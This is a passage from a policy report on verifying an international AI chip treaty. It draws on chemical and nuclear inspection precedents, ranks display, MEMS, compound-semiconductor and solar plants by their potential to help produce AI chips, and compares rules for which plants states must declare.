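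A clean record is therefore good evidence against widespread cheating but almost no evidence against a single hidden line. This matters more for chips than for chemicals if a few dozen wafers could supply the logic for a banned training run. Random visits to 3 per cent of the adjacent plants each year would be very unlikely to find the one plant making those wafers.

A 15 per cent risk over five years might still deter a government that would lose a great deal from exposure. But the government could lower that risk by choosing a site that inspectors had recently cleared. In 2019, after some members complained about repeat visits, the OPCW changed the draw to make a quick return less likely. Only 16 of the 162 visits in its 2022 plan were to sites that inspectors had seen before. A chip treaty could remove much of this advantage at no extra cost by reserving more of its visits for sites already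 inspected.

The best evidence for the pessimistic reading comes from Syria, which joined the Convention in 2013. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz 2026), an article that defends funding for the OPCW, recounts that inspectors had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile by 2014, but Bashar al-Assad's government went on using chemical weapons. Syria had declared only part of its programme. When a special OPCW team questioned it about gaps and inconsistencies, Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development facilities and activities involving six more warfare agents. The OPCW still had 19 unresolved issues at the end of 2024.

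More evidence emerged after Assad fell that December, and the OPCW now believes that over 100 locations may have played some part in the programme. In August 2025, experts who had worked for the old government told it of 75 undeclared cylinders, which inspectors expected to find at a military base near Aleppo. Poor security delayed the visit until late January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said somebody had removed them in December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard.

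In this account, the leads came from interviews, documents and close study of Syria's own claims; routine visits to commercial plants are not mentioned. But Syria is an imperfect test of the OCPF rules, because its programme was decades old when it joined the convention. The case shows that a government can leave existing military sites off its first declaration. The OCPF rules address the danger that a government will start a new programme inside a pesticide factory, and Syria's case does not show whether inspections would deter that.

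In February 2026 five European governments said they had concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin that chemists can make in a laboratory. Any such use would breach the Convention, but an assassination needs so little poison that a 200-tonne threshold has no bearing on it. The OCPF rules are designed to detect production on a military scale. Negotiators could make a similar mistake if a chip treaty covered only plants large enough to supply the commercial market.

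Both readings may be partly right. If inspections persuade a government to keep its programme out of commercial industry, inspectors will find nothing there, but the government will have to build or convert a site that lacks the cover of an ordinary business. Satellites, informants or customs officers might have a better chance of noticing such a site. Inspections that pushed a hidden chip line out of a display plant and into a new building would be useful for the same reason.

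The Syrian archives could help settle the question. In January 2026 the new authorities gave the OPCW 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages, which its experts are now analysing. A memo showing that officials rejected a commercial plant because inspectors might visit would be direct evidence of deterrence. If the papers showed that officials never considered inspections, the case for deterrence would be weaker, at least for a government like Assad's.

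If regular visits keep states careful, inspectors should have found more errors per visit in 2022 and 2023, after the pandemic had reduced inspections, than in 2018 and 2019. The Secretariat could also test this with its own reports, although the comparison would measure the accuracy of declarations rather than the temptation to cheat.

Neither test would show whether inspectors can recognise a violation that is in front of them. To find out, a few willing governments could plant mock evidence at some of their declared sites, without telling the inspectors which, and count how often a normal 24-hour visit uncovered it. Negotiators of a chip treaty could run the same experiment before agreeing on any rules, by installing a few chip-making tools in a spare hall at a display plant and sending in a team that did not know whether there was anything to find.

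## Which of these plants could contribute most to making AI chips?

Display plants that have added chip-packaging lines could contribute most, followed by MEMS plants and then compound-semiconductor plants. Solar plants could contribute almost nothing. None of the four industries could print an AI chip's logic dies with its ordinary equipment, but some could do other parts of the work.

### Five tests

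Lithography is the hardest test to pass. The smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

R = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k depends on the process but rarely falls below 0.28. The best deep-ultraviolet machines have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, so they can print features of about 40 nanometres. AI logic needs lines of about 20 nanometres or less. Fabs can reach that with the same machines by splitting a layer across several exposures.

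The substrate is the material a plant builds on. The machines that print the finest layers of AI logic take 300-millimetre wafers of single-crystal silicon. A plant that handles glass sheets or small wafers would need different machines, even for steps it already performs.

Under the international grading system, a class N cleanroom may hold up to 10^N particles of at least 0.1 micrometres per cubic metre of air. Modern fabs are typically around class 5 or 6, but they move wafers in sealed pods with much cleaner air inside. A hidden chip line could do the same in a mediocre room, so a good cleanroom would save time and money but would not be essential.

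A process step is silicon-compatible if the transistors still work afterward. Fabs heat wafers to around 1,000°C and keep out traces of gold, sodium and other elements that ruin silicon devices. A plant may own an otherwise suitable etcher or furnace that its usual materials have already contaminated.

The last test is whether the plant could do advanced packaging. A plant that cannot make logic chips may still be able to package them, because packaging needs much less precision. In many AI chips, the logic dies and memory stacks sit on a silicon interposer, a thin slice of silicon that carries wiring but usually no transistors. Its wires are about 0.4 micrometres wide, some 20 times wider than the finest lines in AI logic. Other designs use wiring in layers of polymer, with lines about 2 micrometres wide.

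### MEMS plants

MEMS plants use silicon, the right material for AI chips, but most of their wafers are only 150 or 200 millimetres across. Many of the plants use lithography machines with a wavelength of 365 nanometres. With a numerical aperture of 0.6 and an easily achieved process factor (k) of 0.55, such a machine can print features as small as about 0.33 micrometres. That is about 17 times too coarse for AI logic but fine enough for a silicon interposer.

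The cleanliness of the line depends on the product. Some firms build a sensor and its control circuit on the same wafer, so they have to keep the line clean enough for transistors. Others use gold, lead-based films or potassium hydroxide, a common silicon etchant, and would have to replace or thoroughly clean their tools before they could make transistors.

The deep etchers and wafer bonders in these plants are the main reason for concern. The vertical wiring in HBM runs through holes a few micrometres wide and roughly ten times as deep, and MEMS engineers routinely etch such holes. But a MEMS plant could not make the memory dies, which need lithography almost as fine as logic does. It would also struggle to convert ordinary memory dies into HBM, because their layout leaves no room for the holes.

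Making interposers is more realistic. A 200-millimetre wafer has room for about ten interposers large enough for an H100-class chip. The 1,600 chips that could complete a banned training run in about a week would need 160 wafers, or 320 if half the interposers failed. A MEMS plant that processes several thousand wafers a month could fit those in without much disruption. Each interposer is larger than the area a lithography machine exposes at once, so engineers would have to stitch several exposures together, which is a known technique. The plant would still need logic dies and HBM from elsewhere.

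### Compound-semiconductor plants

Some compound-semiconductor plants can print much finer features than MEMS plants. The radio amplifiers they make work at high frequencies because the gate of each transistor, the electrode that switches it, is very narrow, often between 0.1 and 0.25 micrometres. But each amplifier has only a few, widely spaced transistors, whereas an H100 has 80 billion.

A few of these plants write their gates with an electron beam, which could in principle draw lines fine enough for AI logic without any of the lithography machines that a treaty would track. The obstacle is speed, because a single beam draws the pattern bit by bit. Suppose that the beam carries 10 nanoamperes, the light-sensitive coating needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, and the pattern covers 30 per cent of a 300-millimetre wafer. The wafer has an area of about 700 square centimetres, so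 one layer takes

(700 × 0.3 × 100 × 10⁻⁶) / (10 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 2.1 million seconds, or 24 days.

A 1,600-chip cluster needs 80 wafers of logic with 20 fine layers each, which would take one single-beam machine about 105 years to pattern. Multi-beam machines are far faster, but most belong to firms that make the master patterns for lithography, and a treaty could track them as chip-making equipment.

Most compound-semiconductor plants also use crystals that cannot replace silicon in AI logic, such as silicon carbide, gallium arsenide and sapphire (a common base for LEDs). The closest match is a plant that grows gallium nitride on silicon wafers. TSMC qualified a second-generation process of this kind in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report*, but on 6-inch wafers (about 150 millimetres), which are half the width that AI logic needs. Gallium also changes silicon's electrical behaviour, so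 a firm that makes both gallium nitride and silicon devices has good reason to keep the tools separate.

Contamination matters much less for an interposer without transistors. Makers of radio chips already thin their wafers and etch holes through them, so a line that makes gallium nitride chips on silicon wafers might be able to make interposers too. The line would probably need more new equipment than a good MEMS plant would.

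### Display plants as ready-made buildings

The machines that print screens typically have an NA of about 0.1. At a wavelength of 365 nanometres and a k of 0.5, they can print features of about 1.8 micrometres, around 90 times too coarse for AI logic. A lens with a higher NA would not solve the problem, because large sheets of glass are not flat enough to stay in focus under it. The depth over which an image stays sharp is roughly proportional to λ/NA², which is about 36 micrometres for a display machine and on the order of a tenth of a micrometre for the best deep-ultraviolet machines.

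Glass also softens well below the temperatures that chip fabs use. Display makers therefore deposit silicon as a thin film, which makes much slower and less uniform transistors than a single crystal does. For these reasons, a display plant's own production line could not make AI logic chips.

The building may still be useful to chipmakers. In *Display makers exit old LCD plants as chipmakers hunt cleanrooms*, Kuo and Chen describe strong interest from TSMC, the HBM makers Micron and SK Hynix, and the packaging firm ASE in the high-specification cleanrooms of old LCD plants.

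TSMC has already made such a conversion at a plant in Tainan, which it bought from the Taiwanese display maker Innolux for NT$17.14 billion (about US$530 million), outbidding Micron. Supply-chain sources cited by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, thought TSMC mainly wanted to avoid a slow environmental assessment. The plant needed only internal modifications, and TSMC could install the equipment within a year. It opened the site as an advanced packaging plant in April 2025, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan chip giant expands CoWoS capacity with AP8 facility* (2025). CoWoS is TSMC's main packaging process for AI chips. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) forecast that small-scale production would start there by the end of 2025.

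A display building thus lets its owner skip planning and construction, but the Tainan case is weaker evidence about making logic chips in one. TSMC installed packaging tools there, and it had more experience and better access to suppliers than a secret programme would. The most advanced lithography machines also need very stable floors, which a display building may not have.

Sales of this kind became common in 2026. Taiwan's display makers are closing their older LCD lines, and Kuo (2026), in *Panel makers turn old fabs into AI-advanced packaging hubs*, describes two ways of using the sites: selling them to chip and packaging firms, or keeping them and moving into packaging. At least six plants changed hands or were under contract during the year:

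- AUO, another Taiwanese display maker, agreed in July to sell a Kaohsiung plant to ASE for NT$6.3 billion, as reported by Kuo (2026), in *AUO sells two plants in two days*.
- TSMC agreed in October to pay AUO NT$38.8 billion for facilities in Taichung, according to 东方财富网's *台积电以约12亿美元收购友达光电台中工厂及相关设施* (2026). They cover two plants, L7 and L5C. Before the deal, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Two AUO Fabs Worth TWD 30B+* (2026) gave advanced packaging as the purpose.
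- SPIL, a subsidiary of ASE, bought one plant from HannStar Display and another from its affiliate HannsTouch, as Kuo, in *SPIL buys multiple Nanke plants to boost advanced packaging capacity*, reports.
- SPIL also agreed in November to buy AUO's Hwa Ya plant for NT$19.7 billion, according to DIGITIMES's *友達華亞廠閃電換手新買家 197億元賣給矽品、處分利益104億元* (2026). AUO had planned to sell it to Quanta, a computer maker, and found the new buyer about a month after that deal collapsed.

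Ownership can therefore change faster than a yearly declaration would show, but converting a working plant takes longer. EconoTimes' *AUO's Handover Date for Two Plants Sold to TSMC Remains Unset* (2026) reports that AUO must first move screen production elsewhere and have customers certify the replacement lines, so its workers don't expect production to end at L5C until April 2027 or at L7 until September 2027. Customers would notice if a government secretly converted a whole display plant, but they might not notice a chip line in a hall that was already empty.

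### Display makers' move into chip packaging

The display makers that keep their old lines are a more direct concern. AI chips now combine so many dies that each package is very large. Large rectangles fit badly on a round wafer, so packaging firms are turning to rectangular panels. TSMC has settled on panels of 310 × 310 millimetres, which have only 36 per cent more area than a 300-millimetre wafer. But industry sources cited by TrendForce expect each panel to hold nine to twelve chips, compared with four on a wafer, because less space is wasted at the edges.

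Display makers have handled much bigger panels for decades. They know how to move large sheets of glass, align patterns across them and deposit uniform films, and their lithography is fine enough for polymer wiring. Several of Taiwan's display makers already package chips in volume on panels of up to 620 × 750 millimetres, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Accelerates CoPoS Development* (2026). But these chips are for power management and radio, and need much simpler packages than AI chips do.

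Innolux is the closest to packaging AI chips itself. *群創攻先進封裝！首發Chip Last平台 2027年下半年拚量產* (陳, 2026) reports that Innolux announced a new packaging process in September 2026, with AI chips among its main targets, and plans to start volume production in the second half of 2027. The process is "chip last", meaning that the plant builds the wiring before it attaches the dies, so a wiring fault does not waste an expensive die. Innolux uses panels of 620 × 670 millimetres with lines and gaps as narrow as 2 micrometres. It also offers customers production space in its display buildings, ready for them to install equipment, and testing before and after packaging.

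One of these panels has room for four of TSMC's panels, or 36 to 48 large AI chips if they are packed as densely as TrendForce's sources expect. Fewer than 50 panels could carry 1,600 chips. A line's output could therefore be significant for a treaty long before it was large enough to affect Innolux's finances.

Display makers are also developing glass-core substrates, the boards that hold a finished stack of dies and wiring. The plant drills tiny holes through a sheet of glass, fills them with copper and adds layers of wiring on both sides. Glass stays flatter than the plastic that most substrates now use, which helps as packages grow. TSMC confirmed in June 2026 that it was working on glass cores with Innolux and the Japanese substrate maker Ibiden, according to TrendForce. In July, *Innolux 1H26 revenue hits 5-year high on auto, advanced packaging* (Kuo, 2026) described Innolux as entering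 TSMC's advanced packaging supply chain. AUO is further behind. It planned pilot lines for late 2026, but investors cited by TrendForce expect the work to contribute little to its business until after 2030.

BOE, a display maker with strong government backing, is the leader in China. In the first half of 2026 it finished a pilot line that can make 1,000 panels a month, and its target product is glass substrates for large computing chips, according to 每日经济新闻's *京东方A：玻璃基封装载板试验线已通线并送样客户进入技术测试阶段* (2026). Some Chinese customers had begun technical tests by June, though BOE had no volume production. By October, its 24-layer samples, more than 100 millimetres on each side, had passed several reliability tests, according to DIGITIMES's *BOE's 24-layer glass substrates reach AI chip packaging trials* (2026).

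BOE's rivals have done less. TCL CSOT aimed to have samples by the end of 2026 and Tianma was still doing preliminary research, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Display Panel Makers Explore Glass Substrates Business*. Zhou Hua, a Cinno Research analyst quoted in the article, expects Chinese display makers to begin small-scale supply in 2027 at the earliest and large-scale supply between about 2028 and 2030. He says most of them lack working relationships with chip firms. A government that wanted to make AI chips in secret could arrange those relationships, so commercial forecasts may overstate how long supply would take.

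Even a pilot line could supply a banned cluster. If BOE uses 510 × 515 millimetre panels, a common size for making substrates, each panel has room for 16 substrates of the size BOE has sampled. At full capacity the line could then make 16,000 substrates a month, before subtracting rejects, which is ten times what a 1,600-chip cluster needs.

Former display buildings have joined the AI chip supply chain, most clearly through TSMC's plant in Tainan, but the display makers' own lines were still supplying samples and preparing for production in late 2026. Still, a line built to package AI chips or make their substrates is at least "potentially producing" in the MIRI draft's sense, so it should come under the treaty's main monitoring rules even if the same site also makes televisions. There is a weaker case for covering lines that package only power or radio chips on similar equipment, though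 they could switch to AI chips more easily than an ordinary screen line could.

Display makers do not control a bottleneck. Most AI chips sit on plastic-based substrates from other suppliers, and glass may not become common until the 2030s. TrendForce lists several unsolved problems with glass, including cracks from drilling, holes that are hard to fill with metal, and layers that warp because they expand at different rates. Packaging also requires logic dies and HBM. Monitoring display makers' packaging lines matters most if a state has a secret stock of both and lacks only a place to assemble them.

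Display makers are also moving into wafers. *BOE, Chinese panel makers' chip push tightens the squeeze on South Korea* (Chen, July 2026) links their push into chips to a fab for 12-inch (300-millimetre) wafers, reportedly due to start mass production in late 2026. Any such plant is a fab, and the treaty should treat it as one regardless of who owns it.

### The four kinds of solar plant

Polysilicon plants make purified silicon, and chip wafers start from a purer grade of the same material. Solar-grade silicon is roughly 99.9999999 per cent pure, while chips need silicon with around a hundredth of the impurities. A 300-millimetre wafer weighs only about 130 grams, so the 80 wafers of logic for a 1,600-chip cluster contain about 10 kilograms of silicon. Even with heavy losses in production, a few dozen kilograms would be enough. Large polysilicon plants make tens of thousands of tonnes a year,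 so no plausible inspection of their output could detect such a small diversion.

Solar wafer plants melt polysilicon, grow crystals and saw them into thin squares. The largest solar wafers are 210 millimetres on each side and come from crystals almost as wide as a 300-millimetre chip wafer. However, solar wafers are much thinner than chip wafers and lack the polish and flatness that fine lithography needs. A plant could buy polishing equipment, but a state would find it easier to divert a few boxes of polished wafers from the millions that fabs use each month.

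Among solar plants, those that make cells have the most in common with a chip fab. Their furnaces and film-deposition machines do similar jobs, and the plants already receive hazardous gases such as silane. But the finest features on an ordinary cell are usually printed metal lines 20 micrometres wide or more, about 1,000 times wider than the lines in AI logic. The rooms are also dirtier than a fab's, and the tools handle thin square wafers at high speed. A hidden chip line could use the building, the power supply and perhaps some of the gas systems, but it would have to bring in nearly all its equipment.

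Solar module plants connect finished cells and seal them under glass. Apart from floor space and electricity, they could contribute no more to a chip line than an ordinary electronics factory could.

### The ranking

In the table, 2 means close to what AI chip production needs, 1 means useful for part of the work or after substantial changes, and 0 means of little use.

| Plant type | Lithography | Substrate | Cleanroom | Silicon-compatible steps | Advanced packaging | Overall grade |
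|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display plant with a chip packaging line | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | High |
| MEMS | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Medium |
| Ordinary display plant | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Medium |
| Compound semiconductor on silicon wafers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Medium |
| Compound semiconductor on other crystals | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Low |
| Solar cell | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Low |
| Solar wafer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low |
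| Polysilicon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low |
| Solar module | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low |

The overall grade is not the sum of the scores. Display plants with a packaging line rank above MEMS plants, despite scoring fewer points, because the display plants' owners are already preparing to make parts of AI chips. An ordinary display plant gets a medium grade almost entirely because of its building.

All the overall grades are judgements. The lithography scores are the most certain, because they follow from the physics of the machines. Company announcements support the packaging score for display plants that have moved into packaging. The cleanroom and process scores describe a typical plant and are much less certain, especially for MEMS and compound semiconductors. A MEMS plant would deserve a high grade if it had 300-millimetre wafers, deep etchers and a line clean enough for transistors, but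 a low one if it made simple pressure sensors on old 150-millimetre tools.

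## What should oblige a plant to be declared?

Two MEMS plants can deserve opposite grades, so a plant's industry doesn't always show whether other states need to know about it. The declaration trigger, the test for which plants a state must report, could instead be based on size, output, equipment or recent changes. The choice depends partly on whether negotiators worry more about plants that do part of the work on AI chips or about hidden chip production lines.

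### Five possible triggers

An industry trigger would require states to declare every plant in a named industry, such as displays, whatever the plant contained. It would be easy to check, because firms advertise what they make and anyone could compare a state's list with trade directories and company accounts. It would miss sites that belong to no industry, such as a laboratory or an empty factory. It could also become outdated, because the treaty's wording would last for decades while industries changed. A treaty drafted in 2015 might sensibly have exempted display plants, but by 2026 some of their owners were preparing to package AI chips.

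A size trigger would require a plant to be declared if its cleanroom area or electricity supply exceeded a set threshold. This suits a search for places where chipmaking could be hidden, and the threshold would go out of date slowly. Satellites can measure a building's roof but not how much of the building is cleanroom. The local utility knows how much power the site draws, but power is the worse measure because a closed plant uses very little. Both measures would miss small production lines.

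A declaration rule based on yearly output, measured in panels, wafers or gigawatts of solar cells, would have the same weakness as the Chemical Weapons Convention's tonnage rule. Company reports and shipping data would allow a rough check of output, but a threshold high enough to exempt small plants would be far above the dangerous amount. With a threshold of 1,000 large panels a month, for example, a plant could package more than 30,000 AI chips a month without declaring it. A closed plant would not have to be declared, because it has no output. The threshold would also need revising whenever an industry moved to larger sheets or wafers.

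With an equipment trigger, a state would declare any plant that had listed tools for lithography, etching, packaging or ion implantation (which shoots atoms into silicon to form transistors). This trigger comes closest to measuring what a plant could do. Toolmakers' sales and service records provide a check on these declarations, at least when the toolmaker is in another country. The trigger would miss an empty building until the first listed tool arrived. It would also go out of date faster than the other triggers, because the list has to keep up with the technology.

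A change trigger would require owners to declare a plant when they built, closed, sold or converted it. It would have covered every Taiwanese display plant that changed hands in 2026. Land registries, planning permits, stock-exchange filings and satellite images would reveal many unreported changes, and the rule would hardly become outdated. But it would miss any plant that looked the same from year to year, and any change made before the treaty took effect.

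A yearly declaration would be too slow for this trigger, since AUO replaced the buyer of its Hwa Ya plant within about a month. Advance notice would work better, and the chemical regime has a precedent. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires US firms to declare a new Schedule 1 facility at least 200 days before it makes more than 100 grams of those chemicals.

### The nuclear model

Nuclear safeguards offer an alternative to the Chemical Weapons Convention's approach. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Until the early 1990s, its inspectors mainly checked that nuclear material at declared sites stayed in peaceful use. As the Carnegie Endowment (2012) explains, these checks tested whether a state's declaration was correct but not whether it was complete.

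After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA found nuclear activities at 30 sites in Iraq, only one of which Iraq had declared, according to the Washington Institute, a US think tank. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, says major parts of the programme were far from any declared site. Other work went on at declared sites, in buildings that inspectors had no right to enter during routine visits. A chip line could likewise be hidden in an undeclared plant or in a part of a declared plant that inspectors don't visit.

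The response was the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), usually known as the Additional Protocol. It is voluntary, but it binds a state that accepts it. Article 2 requires the state to describe every building on its nuclear sites and provide a map. The state must also report the "scale of operations" at every location where any of the 15 activities in Annex I takes place. These include making centrifuge parts, zirconium tubes and nuclear-grade graphite, so the rule covers factories that may never handle nuclear material. The state must update these reports by 15 May each year or confirm that nothing has changed.

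IAEA inspectors can visit an Annex I factory only to resolve a question about the state's declaration or an inconsistency in it, whereas ordinary chemical plants are subject to spot checks. Article 4 bars the IAEA from "mechanistically or systematically" verifying what states report. Inspectors normally let the state explain first, and they give at least 24 hours' notice. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means.

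The advantage of this approach for adjacent plants is that inspectors' workload would depend on the number of open questions, not the number of plants. But inspectors need evidence to raise those questions. The IAEA can get it from swabs and soil samples, because work with uranium or plutonium leaves distinctive traces. A chip line leaves nothing as distinctive outside its building, so a chip inspectorate would rely more on documents, images and informants.

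*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure where the Additional Protocol applies, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. This record is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because few states are known to have attempted serious violations, and a successful one might still be secret.

### How to write a list of tools

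An equipment trigger works only if the equipment list is well chosen. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) describes several disputes that nuclear negotiators had over their list, which a chip treaty would probably repeat.

The IAEA's staff originally wanted each factory's production and capacity. Brazil objected that these figures were sensitive. The United States replied that a large gap between capacity and production might point to undeclared work, and Germany argued that order-of-magnitude estimates would be enough to spot such a gap. The negotiators settled on "scale of operations". Order-of-magnitude estimates also suit display, compound-semiconductor, solar and MEMS plants, provided that states report both total and unused floor space, because a hidden chip line could go in the unused part.

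Belgium wanted to limit export reports to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, while the United States preferred technical parameters because a test of purpose depends on what the exporter believes. The final export list still uses Belgium's phrase in many entries. The phrase works for a reactor vessel, which has few other uses, but a similar test for AI chips would leave almost nothing on a list of chip-making tools, since hardly any etcher is designed specially for AI chips. A chip treaty would therefore need measurable limits, such as the finest line a machine can print.

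*Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2022) recounts a useful distinction that a senior IAEA official made during the talks. Some items are necessary and sufficient signs of a process that makes nuclear material, while others only suggest one. Beryllium was in the second group because other materials can do the same job. The official thought tritium was stronger evidence because its existence shows that there is nuclear material somewhere. The negotiators left both off the list.

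Few chip-making tools would pass such a strict test. Very fine lithography comes close, because AI logic chips cannot be made without it. An ion implanter is only weak evidence, since some display plants use them too. The list could therefore contain a few tools that trigger a declaration on their own, and others that do so only in combination. For example, a deep etcher and a wafer bonder at the same site would suggest that the plant can stack memory.

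The IAEA's staff also wanted states to report maintenance, arguing that a state might not have made the sensitive equipment it used but would certainly need to maintain it. Several states objected, and the final list omits maintenance. The idea would be worth reviving for chips, because advanced lithography machines need frequent servicing and spare parts. A declaration could name the firm that services each machine.

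Updating the list may be the hardest part. The IAEA's Board can amend the Protocol's lists on expert advice, but Mayhew found that it had not done so in 25 years. A committee that considered the idea met six times after 2005 without agreeing on any recommendations. The chemical regime has been almost as slow. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), members first amended the schedules of chemicals in 2019, 22 years after the Convention came into force. The handbook, which is non-binding, went through three revisions between 2014 and 2022.

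The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, would let the head of the Technical Body make urgent changes to some rules. The changes would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved them. This power covers training limits, the size of chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research, but not the definition of chip-making equipment. Extending it to a tool list would at least keep a new kind of machine from escaping declaration while governments argued.

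### Five test cases

Suppose that the five triggers work as follows:

- **Industry:** the plant currently makes displays, compound semiconductors, solar cells or MEMS.
- **Size:** it has at least 10,000 square metres of cleanroom of any grade.
- **Output:** it makes at least 10,000 wafers or sheets a month, or a gigawatt of solar cells a year.
- **Equipment:** it has lithography that can print lines of 0.5 micrometres or finer on silicon wafers at least 150 millimetres across, a deep etcher together with a bonder for such wafers, or copper-plating tools for large panels.
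- **Change:** its owner built, closed, sold or converted all or part of it in the past year.

The equipment list includes copper plating because lithography cannot distinguish a packaging line from an ordinary display line. Packaging needs thick copper wiring that most screens do not, and manufacturers usually make it by plating.

All five test plants are invented. The LCD plant closed two years ago and sold its tools, but it still has 50,000 square metres of cleanroom and a heavy power supply. The MEMS foundry has 4,000 square metres and processes 5,000 wafers a month, some of them carrying simple control chips. The solar plant makes 10 gigawatts of cells a year in a very large building and has no lithography. The university pilot line finishes twenty 200-millimetre wafers a week and has an electron-beam writer, a deep etcher and a bonder. The fifth is a large, busy display plant that added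 a packaging line this year.

| Plant | Should the state declare it? | Industry | Size | Output | Equipment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed LCD plant | Yes | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| MEMS foundry with simple logic | Yes | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Large solar cell plant | No | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| University pilot line | Yes | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
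| Display plant with packaging line | Yes | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The answers in the second column are debatable, most of all for the solar plant, which could be listed as a possible hiding place for a chip line. But it would offer the line little beyond space and power, so the same reasoning would cover battery factories and many other large industrial buildings.

Even the small university line could process the 160 wafers of interposers for a 1,600-chip cluster in eight weeks, or 16 weeks if half the interposers failed. The MIRI draft separately restricts research into making better AI chips, which might bring inspectors to the same laboratory. Whether it did would depend on what the researchers were studying rather than on what their tools could make.

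An output trigger would misclassify every plant except the display plant with a packaging line, which is so large that almost any rule would cover it. Even for that plant, the industry, size and output triggers would put the site on the list without revealing that it packages chips.

The equipment trigger gives the right result in four cases and fails only on the closed LCD plant, which has no tools left. The change trigger would have covered that plant only in the year it closed. The Additional Protocol deals with a similar problem by distinguishing a "closed-down" facility from a "decommissioned" one, whose essential equipment the owner has removed or made inoperable. For a potential hiding place, the essential equipment is the air handling and the power supply. An LCD plant that still had both would count as closed-down rather than decommissioned, even if all its production tools were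 gone.

Under the chemical weapons regime, an American plant that expects its output to fall below the inspection threshold can file a "Change in Inspection Status" form so that the OPCW doesn't select it early in the following year. That makes sense if the danger comes from making chemicals, but under a chip treaty an idle production hall would be a reason to ask more questions.

A rule that required a declaration from any plant with listed equipment or a large area of high-grade cleanroom would give the right result in all five cases. If the size test covered sites with at least 10,000 square metres built to class 6 or better, whether or not in use, it would include the closed LCD plant and leave out the solar plant. It would also cover an ordinary display plant with a spare hall, which has no listed tools and may show no change. A declared plant would then have to give advance notice of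 construction, closure, sale or conversion. Five invented cases are not enough to set the thresholds, so governments should try the rule on their own lists of plants before agreeing to it.

### A model declaration

The OPCW's *Declaration of "Other Chemical Production Facilities"* (2013) fits on one page, and a chip treaty's form could too. The version below, for an invented plant, keeps the OPCW form's basic layout and use of ranges, and adds entries for buildings, unused space, tools and changes.

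| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Site | Arden Display Works |
| Owner and operator | Arden Display plc |
| Location | 52° 20′ 10″ N, 1° 45′ 30″ W (map attached) |
| Reason for declaration | Listed tools; area of high-grade cleanroom |
| Main activities | LCD screens for cars; packaging of power-management chips on panels |
| Buildings | A: LCD line, in use. B: packaging line, in use. C: former LCD line, closed in May, cleanroom intact |
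| High-grade cleanroom, total | 30,000 to 100,000 square metres |
| High-grade cleanroom, not in use | 10,000 to 30,000 square metres |
| Peak electricity demand | 10 to 50 megawatts |
| Output | LCD: above 10,000 sheets a month. Packaging: 100 to 1,000 panels a month |
| Listed tools | Copper-plating tools for panels: 1 to 5. Fine lithography for wafers: none. Deep etcher with wafer bonder: none |
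| Servicing of listed tools | The toolmaker |
| Changes since last year | Building C closed and its tools sold; one plating tool added in building B |
| Changes expected next year | Sale of building C; no buyer yet |
| Certification | Signed by the plant director as true and complete |

Under the nuclear approach, the Technical Body would ask the government who will take over building C at Arden, and would request a visit only if the answer was unsatisfactory. If the declaration form treated the site as a single unit, as the OPCW's does, the Technical Body would have no reason to ask.

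The ranges protect commercial secrets, but they also limit what outsiders can learn. If building B switched to large AI chips, even 100 panels a month could carry at least 3,600 of them, more than twice what a 1,600-chip cluster needs. Outsiders can therefore learn little about the danger from the output range, and the declaration is useful mainly because it shows that a packaging line exists.

Negotiators would also have to decide who sees each entry. The OPCW's form marks the items that other members can obtain, and a chip treaty could similarly share a site's name and activities while keeping its tool list confidential. But governments hold most satellite images and intelligence, so if only the Technical Body saw the tool list, the states best placed to spot a false entry could not check the list against their own information. One compromise would be to show the full form to members of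 the Executive Council.

### The value of a declaration without inspections

If Arden's owner had declared building C closed, a satellite image of lorries and fresh gas tanks there would contradict the declaration. The image would mean little if Arden had never reported anything. Trade records could also expose a false declaration. Under the Additional Protocol, states report exports of listed equipment every quarter, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm them. If a foreign toolmaker had shipped a fine lithography machine to Arden, the plant's tool entry of "none" would be false.

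A duty to declare would also leave accusers with less to prove, because a false declaration would itself break the treaty. They would only have to show that the plant had a lithography machine and that its declaration left the machine out. Without the duty, a government accused of hiding a chip line could admit that the plant had the machine and say that it was for sensors. Its accusers would then have to show that the plant was making AI chips.

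National law can make such omissions riskier for individuals. In the UK, firms receive a statutory notice requiring "full and accurate completion" of the declaration form, according to the government's guidance on chemical declarations, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). In the United States, an owner, operator or senior manager must certify that the declaration is true and complete. Such requirements might deter a firm from cheating without its government's knowledge, but they would do little if the government had ordered a false declaration.

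There is no close precedent for relying on declarations alone in a treaty with such high stakes. Baker notes that when the United States and Russia declared their nuclear weapons to each other, they checked the declarations with satellites and inspections. They were also counting missiles and bombers, which are easier to see from above than a machine inside a factory.

### Would a cheat simply lie?

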